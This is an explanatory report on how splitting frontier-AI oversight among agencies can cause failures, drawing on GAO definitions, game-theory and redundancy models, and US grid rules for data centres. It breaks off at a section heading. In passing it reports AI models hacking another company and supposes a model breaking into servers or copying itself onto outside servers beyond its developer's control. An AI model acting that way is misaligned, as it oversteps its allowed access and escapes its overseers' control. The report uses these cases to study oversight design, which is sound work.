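# Interagency fragmentation as a cause of failure in AI safety governance

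## What is interagency fragmentation, and how can one tell that it caused a failure?

Interagency fragmentation is the division of one public task among several agencies, none of which is responsible for the whole. An agency here means any public body with its own mandate (what a law or order requires and allows it to do), such as a ministry, regulator, security service or testing institute. Governments divide much of their work this way, often for good reasons. This matters for AI policy because the most capable models fall under many agencies' mandates at once, so when a government reacts late to a danger, or not at all, fragmentation is an obvious possible cause.

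Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can perform a wide variety of tasks from writing text to programming, and the systems that companies build on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that began with a summit of governments in 2023, sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable behaviour and, at the extreme, loss of human control) and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. Events in 2026 gave governments more immediate reasons to want oversight. In July, models from the US developer OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the start of September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that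 only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In December, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic jointly disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already told the US government.

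### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

The usual vocabulary comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. A 2010 law obliges GAO to report every year on federal programmes with duplicative goals or activities, and GAO has kept the same definitions for this work since 2011. A guide for auditors and policymakers, GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), sets them out:

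- **Fragmentation** exists where more than one federal agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, deals with one broad national need "and opportunities exist to improve service delivery".
- **Overlap** means that several agencies or programmes have similar goals, pursue them through similar activities or strategies, or target similar beneficiaries.
- **Duplication** occurs when two or more agencies or programmes engage in the same activities, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries.

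The closing words of the first definition require a judgment, because they exclude a division of labour that nobody could improve. The scheme also focuses more on excess. Congress had asked about waste, and GAO treats fragmentation and overlap partly as early signs of duplication. The scheme has no term for a danger that nobody handles, which is the more worrying case in AI safety. A *gap* is a danger for which no agency has both the legal power to act and the job of acting. An agency may have the power without being expected to use it, or have the job without the power. When the unit of analysis is a danger instead of a programme, an overlap is a danger that two or more agencies have the power to deal with.

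The same division of work can produce both overlaps and gaps. Suppose that a parliament passes an act under which the government may inspect any dangerous AI model and halt its use. The act assigns models on sale to the public to the science ministry, and models that foreign states are using to the security service. A company sells a model that is good at writing attack software, and its customers include hackers working for a foreign state. Each agency has the authority to step in, so the company may well receive two sets of questions and two incompatible orders. The company also runs a stronger model that it has never sold and uses only for its own research, and this model breaks into another firm's servers. The act covers this model, but neither agency is responsible for it, because it is not on sale and no foreign state is using it.

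In 2014, GAO examined eight federal agencies that oversee the safety of consumer products. The road safety agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission both regulated certain infant carriers that parents can also use in cars, and GAO considered this overlap a benefit because each agency brought its own expertise. But it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Commission regulated some recreational boating equipment. Coast Guard officials described their dealings with the Commission as informal and infrequent, and GAO warned that some potentially unsafe products might go unregulated.

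A long list of agencies proves neither that there is a problem nor that the task is covered. According to GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), a complex task may call for several agencies. The same report describes 13 agencies with overlapping efforts against consumer scams, but the government has no national strategy on scams and the agencies do not collaborate on data about how common scams are. AI policy has similar gaps. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compared federal AI governance documents with expert judgments of how vulnerable each sector is, and found that gaps tend to occur where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where no one is clearly responsible. Documents on cybersecurity may discuss coordination among departments without giving any department a duty. These findings suggest that unclear responsibility contributes to the gaps,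 but a study of documents cannot separate its effect from the difficulty of addressing the harms.

### Four kinds of agency

Four kinds of agency recur in the oversight of frontier AI. The table gives the normal pattern, from which individual countries depart.

| Kind of agency | What it normally sees | What it can compel | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy regulator | Electricity demand, grid connections, reliability of supply | Utilities and grid operators must follow its rules | The legislature and the courts, often at arm's length from ministers |
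| Telecom authority | Phone and data networks, outages, use of radio spectrum | Network operators must meet licence conditions | The legislature and the courts, or a communications ministry |
| Security service | Secret intelligence on foreign states, attacks and software flaws | Little from AI developers, who mostly cooperate by choice | The head of government or a senior minister, with some scrutiny by legislators |
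| Science ministry | Test results for models that developers agree to share | Usually nothing | Its minister and, through the minister, the legislature |

Different bodies hold the legal powers and the technical knowledge. Regulators that can issue binding orders mostly issue them to companies that run power lines and power plants, while the bodies that examine AI models depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

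The US arrangement of 2026 illustrates the lower half of the table. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testing centre, has only a consulting role in this part of the order, and developers give access voluntarily. Reporting lines can also change informally. The testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, belongs to Commerce. But *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former officials who described a recent request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office.

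### Overseeing models and governing the government's own use

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025, and ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch. The figure of 94 circulates in this debate and is easy to misuse as a measure of how fragmented American oversight of frontier AI is.

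Most of the requirements concern how federal agencies buy, use and promote AI. Agencies must compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses, appoint a chief AI officer and publish an AI strategy. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, must run an AI centre of excellence. The ten groups mainly coordinate research spending and give advice, and GAO describes them as having "a role in federal AI use". A few requirements are more relevant to AI safety, such as the Commerce Department's task of maintaining a risk management framework for trustworthy AI. But a department could meet all of its requirements without learning anything about a model that a private developer is about to release. Poor purchasing by an agency is also a different problem from government being unable to find out about a dangerous model and stop it. GAO adds that the requirements are not the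 whole of federal AI oversight, and its count predates the executive order of June 2026.

### Three tests for blaming the split

Showing that several agencies share a task does not show that the sharing did any harm. GAO is explicit that its definitions do not indicate root causes or outcomes, good or bad. Its guide tells auditors to list the possible effects of a division and then to check them against separate evidence. For product safety GAO sent the eight agencies a questionnaire and interviewed officials and industry groups. A claim that fragmentation caused a particular failure needs still more, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Three things should hold:

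1. Some agency held the warning or the power to act.
2. The warning or power did not reach the agency that needed it, or that agency did not use it, because of how the government had split responsibility.
3. A single responsible body with the same law and the same money would probably have acted.

The easiest of these questions to settle, at least where records are open, is whether anyone in government had been warned of the danger or had the power to act on it. A dated report in one agency's files is enough to show the warning, and a section of a statute is enough to show the power. If nobody in government knew of the danger and nobody could have acted on it, fragmentation did not cause the failure, and reorganising the agencies would not have helped.

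The second condition requires that the split between agencies caused the failure, because warnings also get lost inside single agencies when the person who receives them is busy. The split is to blame when a secrecy rule kept a finding from the regulator that needed it, when no channel between the two agencies existed, or when their correspondence shows that each treated the danger as the other's responsibility. The test does not depend on whether rivalry or something else made the agencies coordinate badly, but it does require evidence of how the warning was lost. Public confusion is weak evidence of this. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week when conflicting warnings about the encryption flaws unsettled markets, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had promptly reported the flaws to the government.

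The comparison with a single body is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can rerun the event. The best available substitutes are comparing the same government before and after a merger, or comparing it with a similar country that gave the whole job to one agency. Law and funding have to be the same on both sides of the comparison. Otherwise, the effects of new powers and money that came with a merger would be attributed to the merger itself. The funding held fixed should be the agencies' combined budget, because dividing a task can itself leave each agency with a team too small to do it.

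The invented country meets this condition. Parliament's act covered every dangerous model, so a single agency in charge of the whole act would have been responsible for the research model. If the act had covered only models on sale, a merged agency could have done no more about the research model than the two separate ones. In the boating equipment case, GAO reported unclear jurisdiction and a risk that unsafe products would escape regulation, but it did not point to an accident that a clearer boundary would have prevented. Its report is good evidence of a possible gap, but not yet of a failure.

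Even a sound case against splitting responsibility between agencies does not by itself justify merging them. GAO's definition of fragmentation includes organisations *within* one agency, so fragmentation can persist after a merger if the offices still ignore each other. A merger may also lose some of the specialised knowledge that made the shared regulation of infant carriers useful.

### Rival causes

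Three other causes of failure can look much like fragmentation from outside, with several agencies present and none of them acting.

Another possible cause is that no agency had the legal power to act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators cannot independently determine which AI systems companies run internally, what those systems can do or how the companies use them. Regulators need this information for oversight, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Pooling the staff of every agency in the table would not solve this problem. Legal power is similarly limited under the American executive order, which states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary design could leave gaps in coverage if major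 developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. All three could occur even with a single agency in charge.

Some findings are borderline cases of fragmentation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven jurisdictions have bodies that evaluate AI, but that almost nothing in law depends on their findings. It also found that incident reports are scattered, so no actor has the full picture. The scattered reports fit fragmentation well. The evaluations fit it only if some other agency could have acted on them, because if none could, the cause is a missing law.

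An agency can also fail because it has too little money or skill. ABC News reported that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The executive order also relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury did not specifically request money in its 2027 budget for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order requires it to form. If such a body misses a danger, investigators should first find out whether it had anyone able to spot it.

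The remaining rival explanation is a political choice not to act. If a president or prime minister with authority over all the agencies receives the warning and decides not to act, the split among those agencies explains little. The Trump administration's stated position in 2026 has elements of this. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, interviewed Scott Kupor, co-chair of the task force that now brings together the administration's scattered AI work. Kupor denied that the administration was inattentive and argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. Right or wrong, that is a reasoned preference for restraint, and dividing duties more clearly among agencies would not change it. Kupor also suggested that regulation might end up divided among federal agencies. Political choice can therefore also cause fragmentation, because a government that wants light oversight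 has little reason to create one strong overseer. The tests can still show that such a split let a warning get lost, but the political choice is then an earlier cause of the same failure.

Fragmentation is harder to prove than rival explanations, even where it caused the failure. Statutes and budgets are usually public, so an outsider can often establish that an agency lacked a power or was short of money. But records of warnings passed between agencies are in internal and sometimes classified papers. In mid-October 2026, the administration had still not released its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as unclear. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research. A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence against fragmentation.

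## How does splitting a task among agencies leave part of it undone?

An investigator who cannot see the papers that passed between agencies needs to know which kinds of breakdown to look for, because each leaves different traces and needs a different repair. Five kinds matter for frontier AI: gaps between agencies' mandates, shared problems that each agency leaves to the others, defence of turf, secrecy rules, and expertise without legal power. There is also a respectable argument, supported by simple arithmetic, that dividing a task makes government more reliable.

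### Mandates that do not meet

In *Designing Agencies* (2011), the law professor Jacob Gersen describes two choices a legislature makes when it hands out power over a subject. It decides whether to empower one agency or several, which he calls exclusivity, and whether to cover the whole subject or only part of it, which he calls completeness. He calls the part that no agency may regulate "underlap", the counterpart of overlap. The unsold research model in the invented country was in a very similar gap.

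Vague drafting can create both overlaps and gaps in agencies' authority. If a statute leaves the boundary between two agencies unclear, officials cannot tell whether both may act or neither may. Courts sometimes resolve the doubt by finding that no agency has authority. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), a case about the Americans with Disabilities Act, the US Supreme Court stressed that no agency had authority to issue regulations under the relevant provisions, even though several agencies administered other parts of the act.

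Agencies also read their own powers narrowly, which Gersen calls under-reaching. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases until it lost in the Supreme Court in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco, and then claimed that it could. A gap can therefore exist in practice even where an outsider reading the statute would find a usable power.

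Gersen suggests that a legislature might even leave a boundary vague on purpose, so that agencies compete to build up expertise and claim the disputed jurisdiction. But Li (2019) found that agencies competing to regulate foreign investment in China became additional regulators instead of alternatives to one another. The incentive to compete also depends on the jurisdiction being worth having, so agencies are unlikely to compete over a danger that brings its regulator lawsuits and blame.

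### Problems that each regulator leaves to the others

Sometimes several agencies clearly have some power over a danger, but all of them hold back. William Buzbee, a scholar of environmental law, named this pattern in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). On a common pasture, each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone shares the damage, so the herders overuse the land. In Buzbee's version, regulators share the opportunity to regulate and underuse it. The first regulator to act pays for the staff and litigation and takes on the quarrel with industry, while the benefits spread well beyond its own constituents. Voters cannot tell which body should have acted, so each faces little blame for inaction.

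A regulator that does act may also turn out to lack the authority. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021) applies the idea to three Hawaiʻi counties that adopted ordinances on genetically engineered crops and the pesticides used with them. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that state and federal law overrode the counties' rules.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled such reluctance as a game in which a group needs only one volunteer. Suppose *n* agencies know of a danger and any one of them could deal with it alone. An agency that acts loses *c*. If at least one acts, every agency gains *b*, which is larger than *c*, and if none acts, they all get nothing.

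An agency that expects another to act should save itself the trouble, and an agency that expects nobody to act should step in. So no choice is best regardless of what the others do. If the agencies are alike and cannot consult, the natural solution is one in which each stays idle with the same probability *q*. That is stable only when acting and waiting are worth the same:

- Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain.
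- Waiting brings *b* unless all *n* − 1 others also wait, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average.
- The two are equal when *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).
- The chance that all *n* agencies stay idle is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs a quarter of what an agency gains from having the danger dealt with, the results are as follows.

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency stays idle | Chance that none acts | Chance that two or more act |
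|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 56% |
| 4 | 63% | 16% | 47% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% | 43% |

A lone agency always acts, because *b* exceeds *c* and there is no other agency to wait for. Each extra agency makes the others less likely to act, and its own chance of acting doesn't fully make up for this. The chance that nobody acts therefore rises towards *c*/*b*, here 25%, but never passes it. In the same equilibrium, four agencies all fail to act about one time in six, and at least two of them do the same job nearly half the time.

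The cost of acting matters as much as the number of agencies. Halving *c* for four agencies cuts the risk of inaction from 16% to 6%, the same reduction as removing two of them. If *c* is 80% of *b*, all four agencies stay idle 74% of the time. The gain *b* is the agency's own, which may be far smaller than society's. Once *c* exceeds *b*, even an agency with sole responsibility does nothing, so the failure comes from its incentives rather than from splitting the task.

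The game simplifies a good deal by assuming that the agencies choose simultaneously, have equal costs and gains, all know about the danger, and can each remove it alone. It also leaves out communication between officials. The game has *n* asymmetric equilibria as well, in which exactly one agency acts and the rest rely on it, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination. Naming a lead agency is one way to select such an equilibrium.

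Some of the assumptions matter less than others. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that inaction still becomes more likely as the group grows when only one of the volunteers has to do the work. By contrast, Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, found that if players dislike unknown odds, the task may become less likely to get done as a small group grows, but is certain to get done in larger groups, where some members always volunteer. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate a tendency and are not a forecast for any real set of agencies.

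### Defence of turf

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies usually want autonomy rather than more power, which may explain why they don't rush to fill gaps. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises his account of the roles within an agency. Operators do the front-line work, managers shield them from political turbulence, and executives guard the agency's turf. These roles often fail to work together, and problems go unaddressed.

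An agency executive who values autonomy has reason to turn down tasks that would distract the staff or bring in new critics. A Goodreads review of Wilson's book recounts that J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement and organised crime, fearing that they would corrupt his men or blur the bureau's focus, and that the US Army worked in 1947 to create a separate air force. The same executive also has reason to keep other agencies out of work the agency already does, and may see cooperation as an intrusion. *Friend or Foe?* reports that national authorities cooperated smoothly on border management, where working together helped them do their jobs, but protected their turf in law enforcement, where cooperation threatened their distinctive reputations.

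In frontier AI, for example, a signals intelligence agency might regard assessing commercial models as a distraction from espionage and still refuse to show a civilian institute how it assesses them. But it is easy to accuse an agency of guarding its turf. Gersen reports only mixed evidence that agencies build empires, and says scholars generally agree that nobody knows what a typical agency is trying to maximise. The charge needs evidence such as a declined request or a memo objecting to a rival's involvement, not just the fact that two agencies failed to cooperate.

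### Secrecy rules

Secrecy can keep a warning from the agency with the power to act on it, even when every official involved wants to help. Governments restrict classified material to people who have a security clearance and need the material for their work. A security service with a secret report on a model may find that nobody at the relevant regulator qualifies. If it passes on its conclusion without the evidence, the regulator must decide whether to issue an order it could not defend in open court. If it passes on nothing, the regulator may not know there is a report to ask for. Commercial confidentiality has a similar effect when developers give test results to a testing institute voluntarily, because an institute that forwards them to a regulator may get none next time.

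Officials tend to apply rules on sharing information more widely than the text requires, because leaking information is more likely to end their careers than withholding it. In August 2001, for example, FBI headquarters told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the 11 September hijackers, because of the rules separating intelligence from criminal work. The US commission on the attacks concluded in 2004 that the rules had allowed the investigator to take part. Both offices belonged to the FBI, so merging agencies would not have removed this barrier.

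### Expertise without legal power

The last mechanism can operate without secrecy or rivalry. Suppose testers at a science ministry find that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. They cannot order the developer to withhold it, so they write to a regulator that can. The developer disputes the finding, and nobody at the regulator can judge it. The regulator's staff wait for a second opinion because that is the safe choice for them, and customers start using the model in the meantime.

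An agency that uses its power outside its expertise risks losing in court. *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) concerned a ruling by the US attorney general, who enforces federal drug law, that doctors could not prescribe controlled drugs for assisted suicide. The Supreme Court declined to defer to him, partly because the health secretary had the medical expertise. In 2024 the Court abandoned the general doctrine of deference behind such cases, but an agency must still persuade judges that it understands what it regulates.

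Gersen argues that the division of powers affects which agencies become expert, because an agency learns more about a subject when that knowledge may win it authority. A testing body with no prospect of legal power therefore has little reason to learn what evidence a court would accept, and a regulator that expects others to do the testing has little reason to hire people who understand models. The longer the split lasts, the harder it becomes for either to do the other's work.

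### The case for redundancy

Martin Landau, a political scientist, opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Reformers of public administration wanted each task done in exactly one place, which Landau thought was dangerous. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts by adding enough spares. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau's main claim that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability.

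Suppose four agencies each look for dangerous capabilities in new models, and each has a 60% chance of catching a given danger. One agency alone would miss it 40% of the time. If the agencies' errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. A fifth agency of the same quality would reduce this to about 1%.

Landau also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" cannot detect its own errors because it has nothing to compare its results with. The blog's own example is rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch, and only SpaceX's cheaper rocket showed that a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million. Two institutes that test the same AI model by different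 methods can likewise check each other's results. Gersen points out that several overseers are also harder to capture than one, since an interest group has to win over each of them.

The 2.6% figure depends heavily on failures being independent. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that even in aviation, where Landau found his example, regulators' calculations about redundancy give imperfect predictions. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and all four of its engines stopped. Engineers call a shared source of failure like the ash a common cause. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, states the general rule that adding spares cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk of the common cause.

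Agencies that oversee AI can easily miss the same dangers, for example because they all rely on what the same developer chooses to tell them. Suppose four agencies each catch 60% of dangers. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 2.6%. Now suppose that none of them can detect 10% of dangers, and that each catches two-thirds of the rest, which is still 60% overall. Even if their misses are independent among the detectable dangers, the four together would miss about 11% of all dangers, and a hundred such agencies would still miss 10%.

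The calculation also takes each agency's effort as given. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a game in which a political superior decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies decide how hard to work and which policy to pursue. Redundancy helps the superior when the agencies' aims differ from the superior's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, because the agencies can then leave the work to each other, and several agencies may do worse than one. If the superior can take the task away from an agency that disappoints, a second agency may be unnecessary.

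How much free-riding it takes to cancel the benefit of having four agencies depends on the single agency's budget. If each of the four relaxes and catches only 30% of dangers, they jointly miss 24%, while a single diligent agency with no extra budget misses 40%. The four do worse only if each one's catch rate drops to about 20%. But a fair comparison gives the single agency the combined budget. If the extra staff raise its catch rate to 90%, the four agencies lose their advantage once each one's rate falls below about 44%, which takes only a moderate loss of effort.

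Nuclear security experts have debated the same point. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could reduce security through shared errors, shirking and overconfidence that leads people to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple guard force and found support for two of these three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding some. Ting's model seems best read the same way. It identifies conditions under which redundancy fails, but evidence is needed to determine whether real agencies meet them.

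### Four signals that mean little apart

Landau's spares work because any one is enough, but some dangers become visible only when several agencies combine what they know. Suppose a developer has lost control of a model that is copying itself onto outside servers. The energy regulator sees an odd rise in electricity demand at a data centre, the telecom authority sees unusual traffic, the security service hears a rumour from abroad, and the science ministry has a worrying test result for an earlier version.

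Each of these usually has an innocent explanation. Say that such a loss of control is present in one case in a thousand, that each signal is five times as likely if it is present, and that the signals are otherwise unrelated. An agency should act once the probability passes 25%. Each signal multiplies the odds by five:

| Signals combined | Probability of the danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
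| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 38% |

Each agency is right not to act on its own evidence, and any three agencies would be right not to act on their combined evidence. No agency is shirking or protecting its jurisdiction, and better staff would help only if they made the individual signals stronger. The volunteer's dilemma does not apply here, because it assumes the agencies already know of the danger.

Pooling the signals at one desk solves the problem only if all of them get there. If each agency passes its signal on with probability 0.6, all four arrive just 13% of the time. A chain of four is therefore almost useless at 0.6, even though four independent watchers were reliable at that probability. The chain works 66% of the time if each agency reports with probability 0.9, and 96% at 0.99. But Acquisition Talk calculates that a process with a hundred steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds in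 only 37% of attempts.

### When splitting helps and when it harms

In these models, the number of agencies matters less than whether one agency can do the job with its own information and powers. If one can, adding others protects against its failure, provided that they look in different places or use different methods and that someone above them can tell who has stopped trying. But each added agency makes failure more likely when the job needs every agency's information or consent.

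Noticing a danger and acting on it therefore need different arrangements. A government gains from having several bodies test frontier AI models, especially if some of them do not depend on the developer's account. But it loses if those bodies must then decide among themselves who will confront the developer, because doing so is burdensome and each may hope that another will do it. Under the theoretical models, the best arrangement has many testers, one place where they must send all their findings, and one agency that must respond. The models also suggest that failures caused by the split should be most common when a danger crosses sectors, a warning rests on secret evidence, or a powerful company would contest an order.

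The formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that an agency with competing missions suffers from unclear priorities, but can still outperform separate agencies when the tasks need coordination. Agencies can also coordinate better without overlapping less. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, treat the two as separate choices and argue that when Congress reformed US banking supervision, it never considered that *more* overlap might have stopped banks from choosing the weakest regulator. Such overlap does cost companies money. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues linked redundant bureaucracy in China's public-private partnerships to contractors' compliance costs. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, observe that lawmakers often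 divide powers in ways that require agencies to coordinate, so a division that looks harmful on paper may work tolerably if the agencies can reliably share findings and settle who acts.

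## What can energy regulators and telecom authorities see and do about frontier AI?

Energy regulators often learn about a large AI project before any agency that tests AI models does. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and a company that wants to run them at one site must first secure the electricity. It asks the local utility for a connection, grid engineers study whether the lines and substations can carry the load, and the company signs a contract with a power supplier. If it plans to burn gas on site, it will usually need an air pollution permit too. These steps create records, often before the company has installed any chips.

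Energy regulators can learn of a large new site well in advance. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, proposed in November 2026 to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A year's warning would help an agency prepare to test whatever the site produces. But energy regulators keep these records mainly to prevent blackouts and decide who pays for new lines.

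### Federal rules on large electricity users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between US states. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright noted that FERC had historically not exerted jurisdiction over the connection of large users, but argued that it had always had the authority to do so where a user connects directly to the interstate transmission system. If he is right about the law, this is a case of what Gersen calls under-reaching, in which an agency does not use a power it has.

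Wright wanted to connect data centres faster. His proposal covered users above 20 megawatts (MW), according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025). He asked FERC to finish by 30 April 2026, but in April FERC instead promised to respond by the end of June.

On 18 June FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones. The orders cover how operators study connection requests, who pays for grid upgrades, and how to treat users that generate their own power or can reduce their demand. Each operator also had 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested treating new commercial or industrial customers as large loads if their peak demand at one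 site is at least 50 MW, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes.

These orders fall short of a national rule. McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that FERC only encouraged utilities outside the six regions to make similar changes and left the national rulemaking open. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026) that the narrower approach protected FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. Grid operators filed their answers on 16 November. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes proposals from five of them, and FERC must now rule on these proposals.

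Responsibility for the sites remains divided between Washington and the states. FERC left the siting of power plants and the terms of retail electricity sales to state authorities. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that in October FERC turned down PJM's plan to curtail large users that had not brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction. Even the authority to ration electricity to a data centre is therefore in dispute, and whether a government could restrict a site because of what it trains is a further question.

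### What data centres will have to report

A parallel set of rules would give the authorities more detail. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become binding once FERC approves them. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, requires NERC to file standards by the end of the year for "computational loads", meaning power demand from servers and other information technology. It also requires NERC to draw up rules for registering the companies responsible for these loads.

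FERC could point to several disturbances, documented by NERC, in which computational loads had caused or contributed to instability. Six days after the order, a fault occurred on the network of Dominion, a utility. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports that the network cleared the fault as expected, but data centres cut their demand by roughly 3.8 gigawatts. A sudden loss of demand can destabilise a grid much as a sudden loss of generation can.

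NERC had already planned to file by the end of 2026, but FERC made the deadline mandatory because it reasoned that the problem called for more certainty than voluntary timelines offered. The federal testers of AI models have no equivalent power. This difference comes from the statutes, not from how agencies share work.

The drafts that Meier described in August would require grid planners to collect technical data on each site, including two items of obvious interest to an AI tester:

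- the amount or percentage of information technology equipment at the site, and
- the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment.

Owners would update the data at least every 13 months. The definition of a site lists "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery" as one possible purpose, alongside cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services. Grid planners want this information because different kinds of computing draw power in different patterns. They may need to know that a site's load will swing sharply, but they don't need to know which model is causing it.

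The registration threshold determines which sites the authorities can see. NERC first proposed 20 MW in April and raised it to 50 MW in August, with a connection of at least 100 kilovolts. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the utility CenterPoint Energy, explains the reasoning. NERC expected US data centres to have a total load of about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027, up from 41,800 MW in operation. A 50 MW threshold would capture about 86% of that total, while the 75 MW threshold used in Texas would capture 80%. Missing 14% of the load may be acceptable to a grid engineer, but someone looking for a single dangerous project would worry more about the sites below the threshold, although the largest training sites will be far above it.

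The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The new duties were still proposals in December 2026, and Brinckman expected approval in the first quarter of 2027.

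The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, about a hundredth of NERC's threshold, and exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. A 2024 regulation requires operators to report data to a European database each year, including installed computing power, electricity and water consumption, waste heat and data traffic. The European Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The scheme exists to improve efficiency, and operators do not have to state whether they train AI models.

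### The Memphis turbines

AI companies do not always wait for the grid to supply the power they need. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large training site called Colossus in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, without an air permit. The county health department, which issues such permits, considered turbines staying less than a year exempt.

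In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines. The mayor said only 15 were running. The charity then released thermal images showing heat from at least 33. In July 2025 the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides.

By then xAI had trained its Grok 3 model at Colossus and released it in February, so the permit gave no early warning of the model. Permits normally precede construction, but an exemption for temporary equipment removed that advance notice in the case where the developer was moving fastest. The department could have looked at the site earlier, and critics say it should have. But even a strict department would have been enforcing limits on air pollution, with no authority to ask what the chips were training.

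### Estimating computing capacity from outside

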